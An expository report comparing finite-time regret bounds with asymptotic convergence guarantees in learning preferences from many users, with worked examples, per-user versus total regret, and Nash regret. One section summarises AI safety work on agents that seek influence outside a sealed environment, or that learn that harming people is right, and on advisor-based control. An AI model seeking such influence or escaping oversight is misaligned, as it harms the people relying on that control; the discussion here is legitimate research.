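# Regret bounds versus asymptotic convergence in learning preferences from many users

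## The setting: many users, few questions, and decisions that count from the start

Preference learning is the study of how a computer system can find out what people want, so that it can choose well for them. People rate things, pick between options, correct mistakes or simply carry on, and the system uses what they do to guess what would suit each of them. The problem arises in any service with many users. A search engine ranks pages for people with different aims, a film service recommends titles to people with different tastes, and a chatbot must choose a length, tone and level of detail for somebody it may have no information about.

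The newest case is a chatbot tutor, studied in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026). The tutor can answer in six teaching styles, including rigorous proofs, Socratic guidance and concise cheat-sheets. Students, played by a language model, arrive one after another, ask 24 questions each and do not return. The tutor has no preference data when the first student arrives. The same student may also want a proof when asking for a definition and numbered steps when asking for a computation, which makes the problem harder.

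Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments, fits a single reward function to everyone's choices instead of learning each user's preferences separately, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. If half the users like short answers and half like long ones, no single function can suit them all.

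A system that does try to serve each person would ideally come with a guarantee, a mathematical proof of how well it will do. Such guarantees exist, but some are much more useful to an individual user than others.

### Utilities, queries and answers

A *utility* is a number that measures how good an option is for a given user, with higher numbers being better. In this report, the utilities of the best and worst options on offer differ by at most 1, so a user can lose at most 1 from a single decision. Puech and colleagues similarly rescale every student's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the options.

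Users don't have a ready list of these numbers, and they seldom volunteer even a rough description of them. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) starts from this observation and adds that the criteria that matter change from task to task. So the system has to ask. A *query* is a question to a user whose answer carries information about that user's utility.

Users can answer in several forms. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six, of which the simplest is a rating, say from 1 to 10. A rating refers to one option on its own, but two people who like that option equally may rate it 7 and 9. Many researchers therefore prefer to show two options and ask which is better, based on what Metz and colleagues call an assumption, that people find comparing easier than scoring.

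In a correction, the user rewrites a flawed answer to improve it. This amounts to a comparison between two answers, one of them written by the user, in which the user prefers the new version to the old. Metz and colleagues therefore train on corrections with the same loss function that they use for comparisons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the idea by treating many kinds of feedback as an approximately best choice from a set of options. The set may be explicit, like two answers on a screen, or implicit, like all the corrections that the user could have made.

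### Noisy choices

People misclick, misread and change their minds, so a comparison is evidence about a utility and rarely proof. The standard way to model this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s, and chess ratings use a version of it). Write u(a) and u(b) for a user's utilities for options a and b. The model gives the probability that the user picks a as

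P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (u(a) − u(b))))

The parameter β, a positive number, controls how reliable the user's choices are. Near zero, the user might as well toss a coin. As β grows without limit, the user always picks the better option. In between, the chance of a correct choice depends on how much the two options differ:

| Gap in utility | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.599 | 0.769 |
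| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.982 | over 0.999 |

Errors cluster where the options are nearly equal in value, which is fortunate, because that is where a wrong conclusion costs the user least.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding the same constant to both does not change its value. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal whether a user likes both options or loathes both, but this does not matter for choosing between them.

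The other, more awkward feature is that doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a mild preference reported carefully looks the same as a strong preference reported carelessly. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by assumption. Puech and colleagues assume that β is known and the same for all users. Metz and colleagues assume in their baseline experiments that users never err. Either choice is reasonable for an experiment, but any guarantee about how much a user loses then depends on that assumption.

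### Beliefs about a user

A *hypothesis* is a complete candidate description of users' utilities, complete enough to predict their answers. Before any answer comes in, the system gives each hypothesis a probability, its *prior weight*, and the whole assignment is the *prior*. After some answers it holds revised probabilities, the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects the two:

posterior(h) = prior(h) × P(answers if h is true) / P(answers)

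The denominator is the probability of the answers averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior, and it only makes the posterior sum to 1. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the rule in logarithmic form, where the log of the posterior is, up to a constant, the log of the prior plus one term for each answer.

For example, a system might start with two hypotheses about a single user, each with prior weight 0.5. Under the first, short answers have utility 1 and detailed answers have utility 0. The second reverses these utilities. The system shows one answer of each kind, and the user picks the short one. With β = 1, the first hypothesis gave that choice a probability of 0.731 and the second gave it 0.269, so the posterior of the first is 0.731. If the user picks the short answer again, this posterior rises to 0.881. If the user picks the detailed answer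 the second time, the two choices cancel out and the posterior returns to 0.5.

One answer is enough to settle a question when the user never errs. If the system never asks a user anything and learns nothing about them in any other way, its posterior for that user stays equal to the prior.

### Regret

Knowing what someone wants is useful because of what the system then does for them. The measure of that is *regret*: the utility the user would have received from the best choices in a stated comparison class, minus the utility the user did receive, summed over decisions. For one user and k decisions,

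R(k) = max over s in C of [u(s₁) + … + u(sₖ)] − [u(a₁) + … + u(aₖ)]

Here aₜ is the option the system chose at decision t. C is the *comparison class*, a set of strategies fixed in advance, and sₜ is the option strategy s would have chosen at decision t. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019), a textbook on the field in which regret is the central measure, states the same thing in terms of losses, which are utilities with the sign flipped.

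A regret figure means little unless we know which strategies are in C. The student in our example wants proofs for definitions and numbered steps for computations. Suppose half of the 24 questions are of each kind, and the right style has a utility of 1 and any other style 0. If C contains only strategies of the form "always use this style", its best member scores 12. A tutor that gives only proofs also scores 12, so it has zero regret even though it uses the wrong style on half the questions. If C also contains "proofs for definitions, steps for computations", the same tutor has a regret of 12. Puech and colleagues use this stricter standard, comparing the tutor with the student's best style on every question. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* suggests a much broader standard for a predictor, the best strategy that any living human could carry out.

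Definitions of regret also differ in what they count. In recommendation, *Regret Bounds and Regimes of Optimality* (2017) defines regret as the expected number of recommendations per user that the user dislikes. Puech and colleagues study a tutor that has to show two different answers to every question to get a comparison, and they count the loss from both, a measure known as strong regret. Even a tutor that knew the student perfectly would incur regret from the second-best answer each time, so they subtract this unavoidable part before scoring a method. With only two options, strong regret can't distinguish between methods, because the tutor always shows both and its regret is the same however much it knows about the student. Below, regret counts only the answer the user actually gets at each decision, and the query is a separate event.

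Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 and the name to John Milnor in the same year. Savage disliked the name because it was "charged with emotion" and could mislead people into thinking that the loss necessarily becomes known. His second objection applies here, because a system that gives a user the wrong kind of answer and doesn't ask about it incurs regret but cannot detect it.

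Regret also accumulates from the first decision. Much of machine learning counts mistakes only in a testing phase, separate from training. In online learning, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi writes in the foreword to Orabona's book, the two phases interleave, so the algorithm must decide each case before it gets any feedback on it. It therefore makes its first choice without data, and that choice counts toward regret like the others. The Stanford course draws a similar distinction between measuring preferences accurately and making good decisions now.

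*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* treats the problem more as one of measurement. Its assistant interviews the user first and is scored on how well its final response matches the user's preferences. This approach suits users who are willing to sit through an interview, but many are not.

### How little users say

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in their sample produced about 36,000 turns of conversation. The developers could rate every response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they did so on about 200 turns (0.6%), or roughly half a rating per developer. These were the more active users, since the sample excluded anyone with ten requests or fewer.

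Users' ordinary messages can provide more feedback. Nam and colleagues ran an automatic sentiment check over the developers' messages and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns. The automatic label agreed with human raters in only 75% of the cases they checked, and there were about seven negative turns for every positive one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that positive feedback makes up only 1.25% of user messages in its data, and explains that users often end the conversation once they are satisfied. Silence is thus hard to interpret, because a user who stops typing may be happy or may have given up.

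### The running example

The calculations from here on use one small example. An assistant serves N = 1,000,000 users. Each user brings k = 20 requests, and for each request the assistant chooses between two kinds of answer, short and detailed. The kind that suits the user has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, so a wrong choice lowers the user's utility by 1. The kind that suits a user never changes. Users with the same utility function form a *type*. This example has two types, users who are better served by short answers and users who are better served by detailed ones.

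The comparison class contains two strategies, "always short" and "always detailed". For each user, one of them is right at every decision, so a user's regret is the number of times the assistant gave them the wrong kind of answer.

After each decision, the assistant queries the user with probability q = 0.01, regardless of which answer it gave or how the user felt about it. The user replies truthfully, and one reply reveals the user's type. Because the reply comes after the decision, it can only help with later requests.

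Most of these assumptions make the assistant's task easier than it would be in practice. Real users make mistakes, which the Bradley–Terry model allows for, and those who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are far from a random sample. Their preferences also change with the question, and there are more than two types of user. Even the example's query rate is slightly higher than the 0.6% in the Google logs. If a guarantee is worthless to a user in this example, it is unlikely to be useful under messier conditions.

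If the assistant makes 20 decisions for each user and has a 0.01 probability of asking a question after each one, it asks each user an average of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 questions. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues, which uses what users have in common to ask fewer questions, still asks each new user 10 to 20. This raises the question of what a system that asks so little should be able to guarantee each user.

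## Two kinds of guarantee: beliefs that become correct, and losses that stay bounded

An assistant that asks each user only 0.2 questions on average can still have a theoretical guarantee. Some guarantees establish that the system's beliefs, predictions or choices will eventually be correct. Others limit how much loss can accumulate by a stated time. The difference matters a great deal to a user who makes 20 requests and then leaves, because the first kind doesn't ensure that the system will be right by then.

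### Beliefs that become correct

*Posterior consistency* is the property that Bayesian beliefs concentrate on the true hypothesis as data grow without limit. More exactly, let h* be the true hypothesis and let B be any neighbourhood of it, meaning a set that contains every hypothesis close enough to h*. The posterior is consistent at h* if, with probability 1 when h* generates the answers,

posterior(B after n answers) → 1 as n → ∞

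With a finite list of hypotheses, B can be h* alone.

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this happens under very mild conditions. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) lists them. Apart from technicalities, the answers must be independent draws from a single distribution, and different hypotheses must imply different distributions of answers (*identifiability*). The proof uses the fact that the posterior probability of any set of hypotheses is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. An infinite sequence of answers determines their distribution, and identifiability means that this distribution determines the hypothesis, so the posterior converges to the truth.

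Doob's theorem, however, covers only a set of hypotheses with prior probability 1. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a learner whose prior puts all its weight on a single value. That learner never updates its belief, whatever the data, and the theorem still holds because everything it fails to learn had prior probability zero. An assistant that starts out certain that everyone wants short answers therefore satisfies the theorem. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the covered set very large, but concedes that one cannot tell whether any particular hypothesis belongs to it. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) makes the same criticism.

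The difficulty goes away when the list of hypotheses is finite. Any set of probability 1 must include every hypothesis with positive prior weight, because leaving one out would bring the set's probability below 1. If our assistant gives each of the two types a prior weight of 0.5, it will learn a user's type as long as that user keeps answering.

Schwartz's theorem of 1965 replaces the unknown set with a condition on the true distribution. As *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Multiplex Networks with Multiscale Overlapping Clusters* (2024) explains, the posterior is consistent at every true distribution in the prior's Kullback–Leibler support. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, under the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the candidate's. The true distribution is in the support if, for every positive threshold, the prior gives positive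 probability to the set of candidates whose divergence from it is below that threshold.

This result concerns only the distribution of the data. Inferring the quantities behind the data takes a further argument, which can fail in preference learning. The Bradley–Terry model does not fix the scale of utilities, so a system can learn exactly how a user will answer without learning how much the user cares.

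Doob's requirement of identically distributed answers is also awkward in practice, because an assistant asks different questions at different times. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example with independent but differently distributed data where the analogue of Doob's theorem fails.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins avoided this requirement in 1962 by asking only for good predictions. Let P be the true probability law of the whole stream of observations and Q the learner's. Q *merges* with P if, with probability 1 under P,

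max over events E of |P(E | observations so far) − Q(E | observations so far)| → 0

where E can be any event, including one about the entire future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives their condition, absolute continuity: any event to which Q gives probability zero must also have probability zero under P. A Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis a prior weight w > 0 meets it, because Q(E) is then at least w · P(E) for every event. The condition is also essentially necessary, as *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves.

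Merging concerns only what the learner observes. An assistant that never asks questions has no answers to predict, so its beliefs merge trivially even though it learns nothing about its users.

### Choices that become right

Users experience the assistant's choices, so a guarantee about those choices is closer to what they need than a guarantee about its beliefs. For one user, let Δₜ be the utility of the best option available at decision t minus the utility of the option the assistant chose. The assistant is *asymptotically optimal* for that user if Δₜ tends to zero.

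Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study this for agents in very general environments, where each action can change everything that follows. Their strong version requires the gap in the value of the agent's whole future to shrink to zero. Their weak version requires only the running average of that gap to shrink to zero, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare. They prove that no agent can satisfy the strong version. In some cases, depending on how future rewards are discounted, an agent can satisfy the weak version, but no computer could run it. Choosing between short and detailed answers is a far easier problem.

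None of the definitions so far mentions how long anything takes.

### Guarantees with a number in them

*PAC* stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means that a choice may fall short of the best one by up to ε, and "probably" means that the guarantee may fail with probability up to δ. As defined in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner produces a strategy within ε of the best after at most N(ε, δ) rounds of interaction, where N(ε, δ) is a stated number.

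Our assistant has such a guarantee. After t decisions, the probability that it has never queried a given user is 0.99^t, which first drops below 0.05 at t = 299. One truthful reply settles the user's type, so the assistant is right with probability at least 0.95 from decision 300 onward, but this guarantee is no help to a user who makes only 20 requests.

A *finite-time regret bound* is a stated function f such that R(k) ≤ f(k) for every number of decisions k. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) distinguishes bounds on the expected regret, bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ at a given k, and bounds that hold with that probability at every k simultaneously.

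At k = 20, the bound 10√k equals 44.7, but the user can lose at most 20, so the bound is vacuous and stays vacuous until k passes 100. Anyone can work this out before the system has any users, whereas a limit theorem gives no bound to check at any finite k.

A regret guarantee can also be asymptotic. The Stanford course calls an algorithm efficient if its regret is sublinear, meaning that R(k)/k tends to zero. By itself, this condition does not bound the regret from any user's first 20 decisions.

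### Why neither kind implies the other

Three hypothetical learners each face one user for as long as the user stays. The first gives the wrong kind of answer on the user's first 1,000 decisions and never again. The second is wrong at decisions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and every later power of two. The third always gives a nearly right answer, with a loss of 0.05 each time.

| Learner | Regret after 20 decisions | Regret after 1,000,000 decisions | Does Δₜ tend to zero? |
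|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the first 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Wrong at powers of two | 5 | 20 | No |
| Always loses 0.05 | 1 | 50,000 | No |

Only the first of the three learners converges, but it gives a user with 20 decisions the worst possible result. The third learner does best for that user, although its long-run performance is by far the worst of the three.

Real algorithms behave like the second and third learners. Dann and colleagues define a PAC bound as a ceiling on the number of decisions with a gap above ε, so with ε = 0.1 none of the third learner's decisions count as mistakes. They note that many PAC algorithms stop learning once they have found something good enough, and so incur a small loss permanently. The second learner resembles algorithms with good regret bounds, which can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as these become rare. In Dann and colleagues'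 example of drug treatment, an algorithm with an optimal regret bound can still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment.

They also prove that the two aims can conflict. Suppose one treatment succeeds with probability ½ + ε and a second with probability ½. Another world is the same except that the second treatment succeeds with probability ½ + 2ε. An algorithm that tries the second treatment only finitely often in the first world might see the same results in the other world, where it would then lose ε at every decision forever. To keep expected regret sublinear in both worlds, the algorithm must keep trying both treatments, so it makes infinitely many mistakes in the first world. Therefore, for small enough ε, no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound on all problems of this kind.

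The conflict arises because the algorithm learns about a treatment only by giving it to somebody. In our example, a query reveals the user's type whichever answer the assistant gives, so the assistant doesn't have to make mistakes to learn.

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger standard, *uniform-PAC*, which limits the number of mistakes at every ε simultaneously. They describe it as a new "gold-standard" because it implies both convergence to the best choices and a regret bound, with probability at least 1 − δ. The second and third learners fail it. The first passes, since it makes exactly 1,000 mistakes at any ε below 1. So a learner can satisfy uniform-PAC and still make a mistake on every request a user ever makes. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that uniform-PAC also allows a very bad choice at some late but finite time, though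 our user will have left by then.

Regret can also be zero when beliefs never improve. Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses about a user. Under one, short answers have utility 0.9 and detailed ones 0.1. Under the other, the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. If the assistant asks which kind is better, a truthful user replies "short" in either case, so the posterior equals the prior however many times it asks, and consistency fails. Because short answers are better under both hypotheses, the assistant always gives them, and its regret is zero at every k.

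This lasts only as long as the options stay the same. If the assistant learns to write a medium-length answer with utility 0.7 under both hypotheses, that answer is worse than the short one for the first kind of user and better for the second. The assistant now has to guess, and each wrong guess loses 0.2 or 0.1 in utility.

### More users, more decisions or more queries

A claim that a system "converges as data grow" is incomplete unless we specify which data. In our setting, at least three quantities could grow, with very different effects on a user.

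The first is N, the number of users. With a million users, the assistant collects about 200,000 answers. If 60% of users are better served by short answers, it can estimate this share to within a fraction of a percentage point. But it still assigns a probability of about 0.6 to "short" for the next user, and if it acts on that, four users in ten get the wrong kind of answer until it asks them. More users help an individual only if the assistant can connect that individual with others. Doob's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns a fixed unknown and each new user adds another unknown. With two types and a million users, there are 2 to the power 1,000,000 ways to assign types to people.

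The second quantity is k, the number of decisions per user. Increasing k helps only if the assistant keeps querying. Suppose the probability of a query fell over time, to 1/(t + 1)² after decision t. The probability that the assistant never asks a given user is then the infinite product (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals exactly ½, so about half the users would never be asked anything, even if they stayed forever. With q fixed at 0.01, a user who stays long enough will eventually be asked.

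When the unknown in Doob's theorem is a user's type, n is the number of queries to that user. In our example, at most one query follows each decision, so n cannot exceed 20. An interview before the first request would remove this limit.

### Is there anything stronger to aim for?

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, raised this question about a much more ambitious system in a post titled *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. He had shown, under a few assumptions, that a certain agent is asymptotically "benign" with probability 1, which means roughly that it eventually stops seeking influence outside the sealed room it works in. In the post, he says that an agent that is safe for its entire lifetime would be better.

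Cohen doubts that anyone can prove an agent will be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1, even if it learns human values properly. Such an agent can learn almost any utility function, depending on what it observes, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that people are better off dead. Cosmic rays flip bits in computer memory, and they have a tiny positive probability of flipping exactly the bits needed to produce that sequence. The argument doesn't rule out asymptotic safety, because over time the share of flipped bits settles at a rate low enough for a competent learner to cope with. Cohen considers the cosmic-ray risk worth taking, and asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit.

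In the best reply, a commenter objected to the post's title, arguing that the post shows only that nobody yet has stronger results for value learning. Given Cohen's generous assumption that the agent knows what counts as evidence about human values, the commenter thought a PAC-type bound should be attainable, under which the agent is at most ε suboptimal by time T with probability 1 − δ(ε, T), where δ shrinks as T grows. (The commenter wrote that δ also rises with ε, but it should fall, since a looser tolerance is easier to meet.) The commenter hadn't looked up the relevant theorems and expected them to hold only in restricted settings such as *Markov decision processes*, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. They thought asymptotic optimality is probably the best one can get in general environments.

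The commenter seems right about the main point. Cohen's argument rules out safety with probability exactly 1, but a PAC bound only requires safety with probability at least 1 − δ, and δ can include the chance of failures caused by cosmic rays.

Another commenter offered a regret bound from their existing work on *delegative reinforcement learning*, an approach that *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* credits to Kosoy. The agent can hand any decision to a human advisor, and does so when it isn't sure that an action is safe. The proof assumes a Markov decision process with finitely many states, an advisor who never makes an irrecoverable mistake, and at least a small probability that the advisor picks the best action. Under these conditions, the agent's regret is bounded, and its expected utility approaches the optimum as it gives more weight to the long term. The bound grows with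 the number of hypotheses instead of the number of states, because the agent generalises.

Cohen has since worked on guarantees of this more concrete kind. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues look for bounds on the probability that a given action causes harm. A system could use such a bound to reject the action before taking it.

Our assistant works in a very restricted and favorable setting. A wrong answer to one request does no damage to the next, so there are no traps and the assistant doesn't need an infallible advisor. However, it lacks answers from each user.

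### Batch and online guarantees

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compares two ways to define a good predictor in the Arbital article on online guarantees. Both measure a predictor against the best fixed predictor in a comparison class.

With a *batch* guarantee, a predictor trained on enough sequences predicts a new sequence from the same distribution almost as well, in expectation, as the best predictor in the class. With an *online* guarantee, on any sequence, the predictor's total score from the first prediction onward is close to that of the best predictor in the class.

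Christiano prefers the online kind because the batch kind is "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario". Data that arrive after training normally come from a different distribution, where the batch guarantee no longer applies. An online guarantee makes no assumption about where the data come from, and he thinks it is almost as easy to attain.

The objection to batch guarantees is especially strong in preference learning. If an assistant is trained on people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, its batch guarantee covers only people like them, and the developers in the Google logs hardly ever clicked. A batch guarantee also ignores what users lose while the assistant is being trained on them.

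The size of the regret depends on feedback. If the learner can score every strategy in the class after each round, including those it didn't follow, Christiano expects regret to grow with the logarithm of the number of strategies. If it has to try a strategy to find out how good it is, regret typically grows in proportion to the number of strategies. For 1,000 strategies, these factors are roughly 7 and 1,000. He adds that a learner can't begin to label data correctly until it has seen some labels, which he calls an unavoidable limitation of the framework. An online guarantee also limits only the total regret, not where the errors fall.

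### What speaks for limits

Asymptotic results remain popular because they need much weaker assumptions and are sometimes all that anyone can prove. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, consider an agent that repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. The environment may be only partly observable and may never return to an earlier condition, yet the agent's value still converges, in mean, to the optimum. To show that the agent's regret is even sublinear, they must also assume recoverability, which in essence means that the agent can make up for its mistakes.

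A convergence guarantee also rules out permanent error, which a regret bound at k = 20 cannot do. Permanent error matters for a user who stays for years, because a small loss on every request adds up to more than a bad first week. The assistant that is certain everyone wants short answers has an error that no amount of data will correct, and checking for consistency at every type reveals it immediately. Failing this check is a good reason to reject a system, but passing it is little evidence of how well the system will handle the first 20 requests.

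Requiring good behaviour in the limit can also cause harm. According to *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an agent that explores enough to guarantee strong performance in the limit also explores enough to get itself destroyed, if its environment is even minimally difficult and dangerous. The stakes are lower for an assistant that tries out detailed answers on people who want short ones, but some users get worse answers while it learns. With only 20 requests each, they may be gone before they benefit from what it has learned.

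## Whose regret: the total, the average or each user's

The regret bounds discussed so far concern a single user. Most published bounds cover all the decisions a system makes for all its users. A system can satisfy such a bound and still give some users only wrong answers.

### Four ways to add up regret

*Total regret* compares the system with one strategy that serves everybody. If the system makes T decisions in all,

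total regret = max over s in C of the sum over all T decisions of [u(sₜ) − u(aₜ)]

where u is the utility function of whichever user decision t is for. *Average regret* is the total divided by the number of users or, in much of the literature, by the number of decisions. (A 2026 theorem on diversity among users, discussed later, also bounds an average over users.) *Worst-user regret* is the largest regret of any single user, measured against the strategy that suits that user best.

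*Group regret* is total regret restricted to decisions for users in some set H. Christiano (2017) looks for bounds that hold for every H at once in his doctoral dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant online learning*. Group regret equals total regret when H contains everybody and an individual's regret when H contains only that person. Bounds for every group therefore include the other kinds as special cases, although the bound for a small group may be weak.

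Total regret can mislead because it is measured against a single strategy for all users. Suppose again that 60% of our million users are better served by short answers, and that the assistant gives everybody short answers. Neither "always short" nor "always detailed" would do better overall, so total regret is zero, but the other 400,000 users get the wrong kind of answer all 20 times.

A richer comparison class deals with this problem. Let C contain M = 1,000 rules that choose the kind of answer from things the assistant can see, such as the length of the user's message, and suppose that one of these rules is right for every user. Total regret is then the sum of the users' individual regrets. An algorithm that can score all 1,000 rules after every decision can keep total regret to the order of √(T ln M), though our assistant gets far less feedback than that. For T = 20 million decisions,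 this is about 11,750, or 0.012 per user, ignoring constants.

The bound doesn't say who suffers those 11,750 mistakes:

| Mistakes per affected user | Users affected | Worst-user regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 11,750 | 1 |
| 5 | about 2,350 | 5 |
| 20 | about 588 | 20 |

Every row has the same total and the same average, but in the last row 588 people never get a suitable answer. They might have something in common, such as a language that few other users write in.

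### The argument for a bound on each user

The argument for bounding every user's regret has four premises:

1. Each user makes few decisions, so there is little time to make up for early losses.
2. One user's gain does not repay another user's loss.
3. A user needs a reason to rely on the system, and a good total does not provide one.
4. Bounds on each user's regret are attainable.

The tutor's students make few decisions: they ask 24 questions and leave. The developers in the Google logs averaged almost 100 turns in nine weeks. If each of our users made 2,000 requests instead of 20, the total bound would rise to about 117,500, enough to spoil every request for only 59 users. Longer use therefore reduces the number of people who can have every request spoiled, but any given user could still be one of them. It also helps a user only if the system gets feedback from them, and the developers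 averaged about half a rating each.

Somebody who cares only about total welfare will reject the second premise. On that view, a wrong answer is equally bad whoever gets it, and all three rows of the table are equally good. This position is consistent, but it needs a common scale for different people's utilities. Choices between options don't reveal how much a user cares, so the system has to assume a scale. A per-user bound limits each person's loss on that person's own scale. Adding up losses also assumes that the twentieth wrong answer in a row does no more harm than the first, which seems unlikely if the user has given up on the assistant by then.

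A per-user bound can still allow a large total. If each user's regret is at most 1, the total could be a million, about 85 times the 11,750 above. Someone who cares about total welfare therefore has good reason to want a total bound as well, and one algorithm can satisfy both.

A better defence of the total is that users might accept a small risk of bad answers if it were shared at random, though a bound on the total doesn't guarantee that. If chance picked the 588 unlucky users, each user would have a 0.06% risk of 20 bad answers, which many people would accept when only the length of an answer is at stake.

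On reliance, Christiano gives a case where the total is nearly worthless. Dishonest users of an online marketplace may report whatever suits them, and their low reported losses can then hide high losses among honest users. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, also note that if a service can only recommend, and sometimes recommends an inferior option to learn something for later users, it has to give people an incentive to follow its advice. However, people rely on many things without a worst-case guarantee. A good record among people like themselves is often enough, so the premise about reliance supports bounds for groups at least as well as bounds for individuals.

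Whether per-user bounds are attainable depends mostly on feedback. If the assistant ran a separate learner for each user and could score all 1,000 rules after every decision, each user's regret would be of order √(20 × ln 1,000), or about 11.75 out of a possible 20. With only two rules, it would be about 3.7. Christiano's algorithm, explained in a later section, pools data between users and still has a bound for every group. Its extra regret averages about √(kα) per group member, where α is the fraction of users outside the group. Christiano concedes that this bound is weak for people who have used the system only a few times.

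Our assistant is much worse off, because it never queries roughly 82% of its users. If it has no other information about such a user and always gives the same kind of answer, the user's regret is 0 or 20, depending on their type. Tossing a coin at every request gives either type an expected regret of 10, and no other method can guarantee both types less than that without asking. A total bound doesn't remove this limit, but with a per-user bound the designer at least has to work out how many questions a guarantee requires. One truthful reply from each user after the first request would keep everyone's regret to 1 or less, but it would take a million questions instead of the present 200,000.

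### Nash regret

Another objection is that protecting everybody lowers average performance. Researchers have measured this loss in *multi-armed bandit* problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The usual example is a clinical trial that gives one of d drugs to each of T patients in turn. Each patient is treated only once, so a bad choice can't be made up to that patient later.

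Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, warn that an algorithm can have asymptotically optimal average regret after giving a "sizeable fraction" of early patients no expected benefit. In a large trial, that fraction must be small because it has to shrink along with the average regret, but the number of these patients can keep growing. With two drugs (d) and a million patients (T), average regret of order √(d/T) allows about 1,400 of them.

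Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, replace the ordinary average with a geometric mean. Let μ* be the expected benefit of the best drug and mₜ the expected benefit to patient t. Then

Nash regret = μ* − (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)^(1/T)

Nash regret is named after Nash social welfare, a measure in economics that multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If μ* = 1, and 99 patients have an expected benefit of 1 and one has 0.01, average regret is about 0.01 and Nash regret is 0.045. If the last patient's expected benefit is 0, Nash regret rises to 1. Nash regret is never lower than average regret, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean.

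Standard algorithms can do very badly by this measure. The *upper confidence bound* algorithm (UCB) gives each patient the drug with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the drug's average result so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. Barman and colleagues consider two drugs, one that always works and one that almost never does. In a trial with a million patients, UCB gives the bad drug to between 14 and about 28 of them. Average regret is below 0.00003, but Nash regret is at least 0.999999. The example is extreme because the bad drug's benefit is (2e)^(−T), where T is the number of patients, which is practically zero. If the benefit were 0.01, Nash regret would be only about 0.0001.

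Barman and colleagues' algorithm chooses drugs at random for an initial period, so that every patient has a fair chance of getting the best one. It then favours drugs with high optimistic estimates, in which the allowance for uncertainty also depends on the drug's average result. Its Nash regret is of order √(d log T / T), which matches the best possible average regret up to a logarithmic factor, so by this measure protecting individuals adds very little regret.

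The extra regret is small partly because Nash regret is lenient in large populations. If 588 patients out of a million have an expected benefit of 0.01 and everybody else has 1, Nash regret is 0.0027. This is nearly five times the average regret, but still very small given that 588 people could expect almost no benefit. The measure also uses each patient's *expected* benefit, before the random choice of drug, so a fair lottery counts as fair treatment even for those who lose it.

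In *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, Ghosh (2026) takes the geometric mean over the drugs that patients actually receive. If one drug is worthless, giving it to a single patient makes the product zero. Regret is then at least μ* times the probability that the algorithm ever tries that drug, so no algorithm that explores all the options can drive regret to zero in every such trial. Ghosh therefore assumes that every drug has some benefit. Under this assumption, he recovers essentially the same rate as before and proves a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for the one trial that takes place.

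This stricter measure would be useless for our assistant. A wrong answer has utility 0, so one wrong answer to one of a million users would count as complete failure. If we added 1 to every utility, no user's regret would change, but the measure would become lenient again.

Stricter protection is possible with the *p-mean*, which *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (2024) brought into this field:

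p-mean = ((m₁^p + … + m_T^p) / T)^(1/p)

The p-mean is the ordinary average at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off patient counts. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) found that its regret bound became vacuous in that limit, a result it summed up as "no free fairness".

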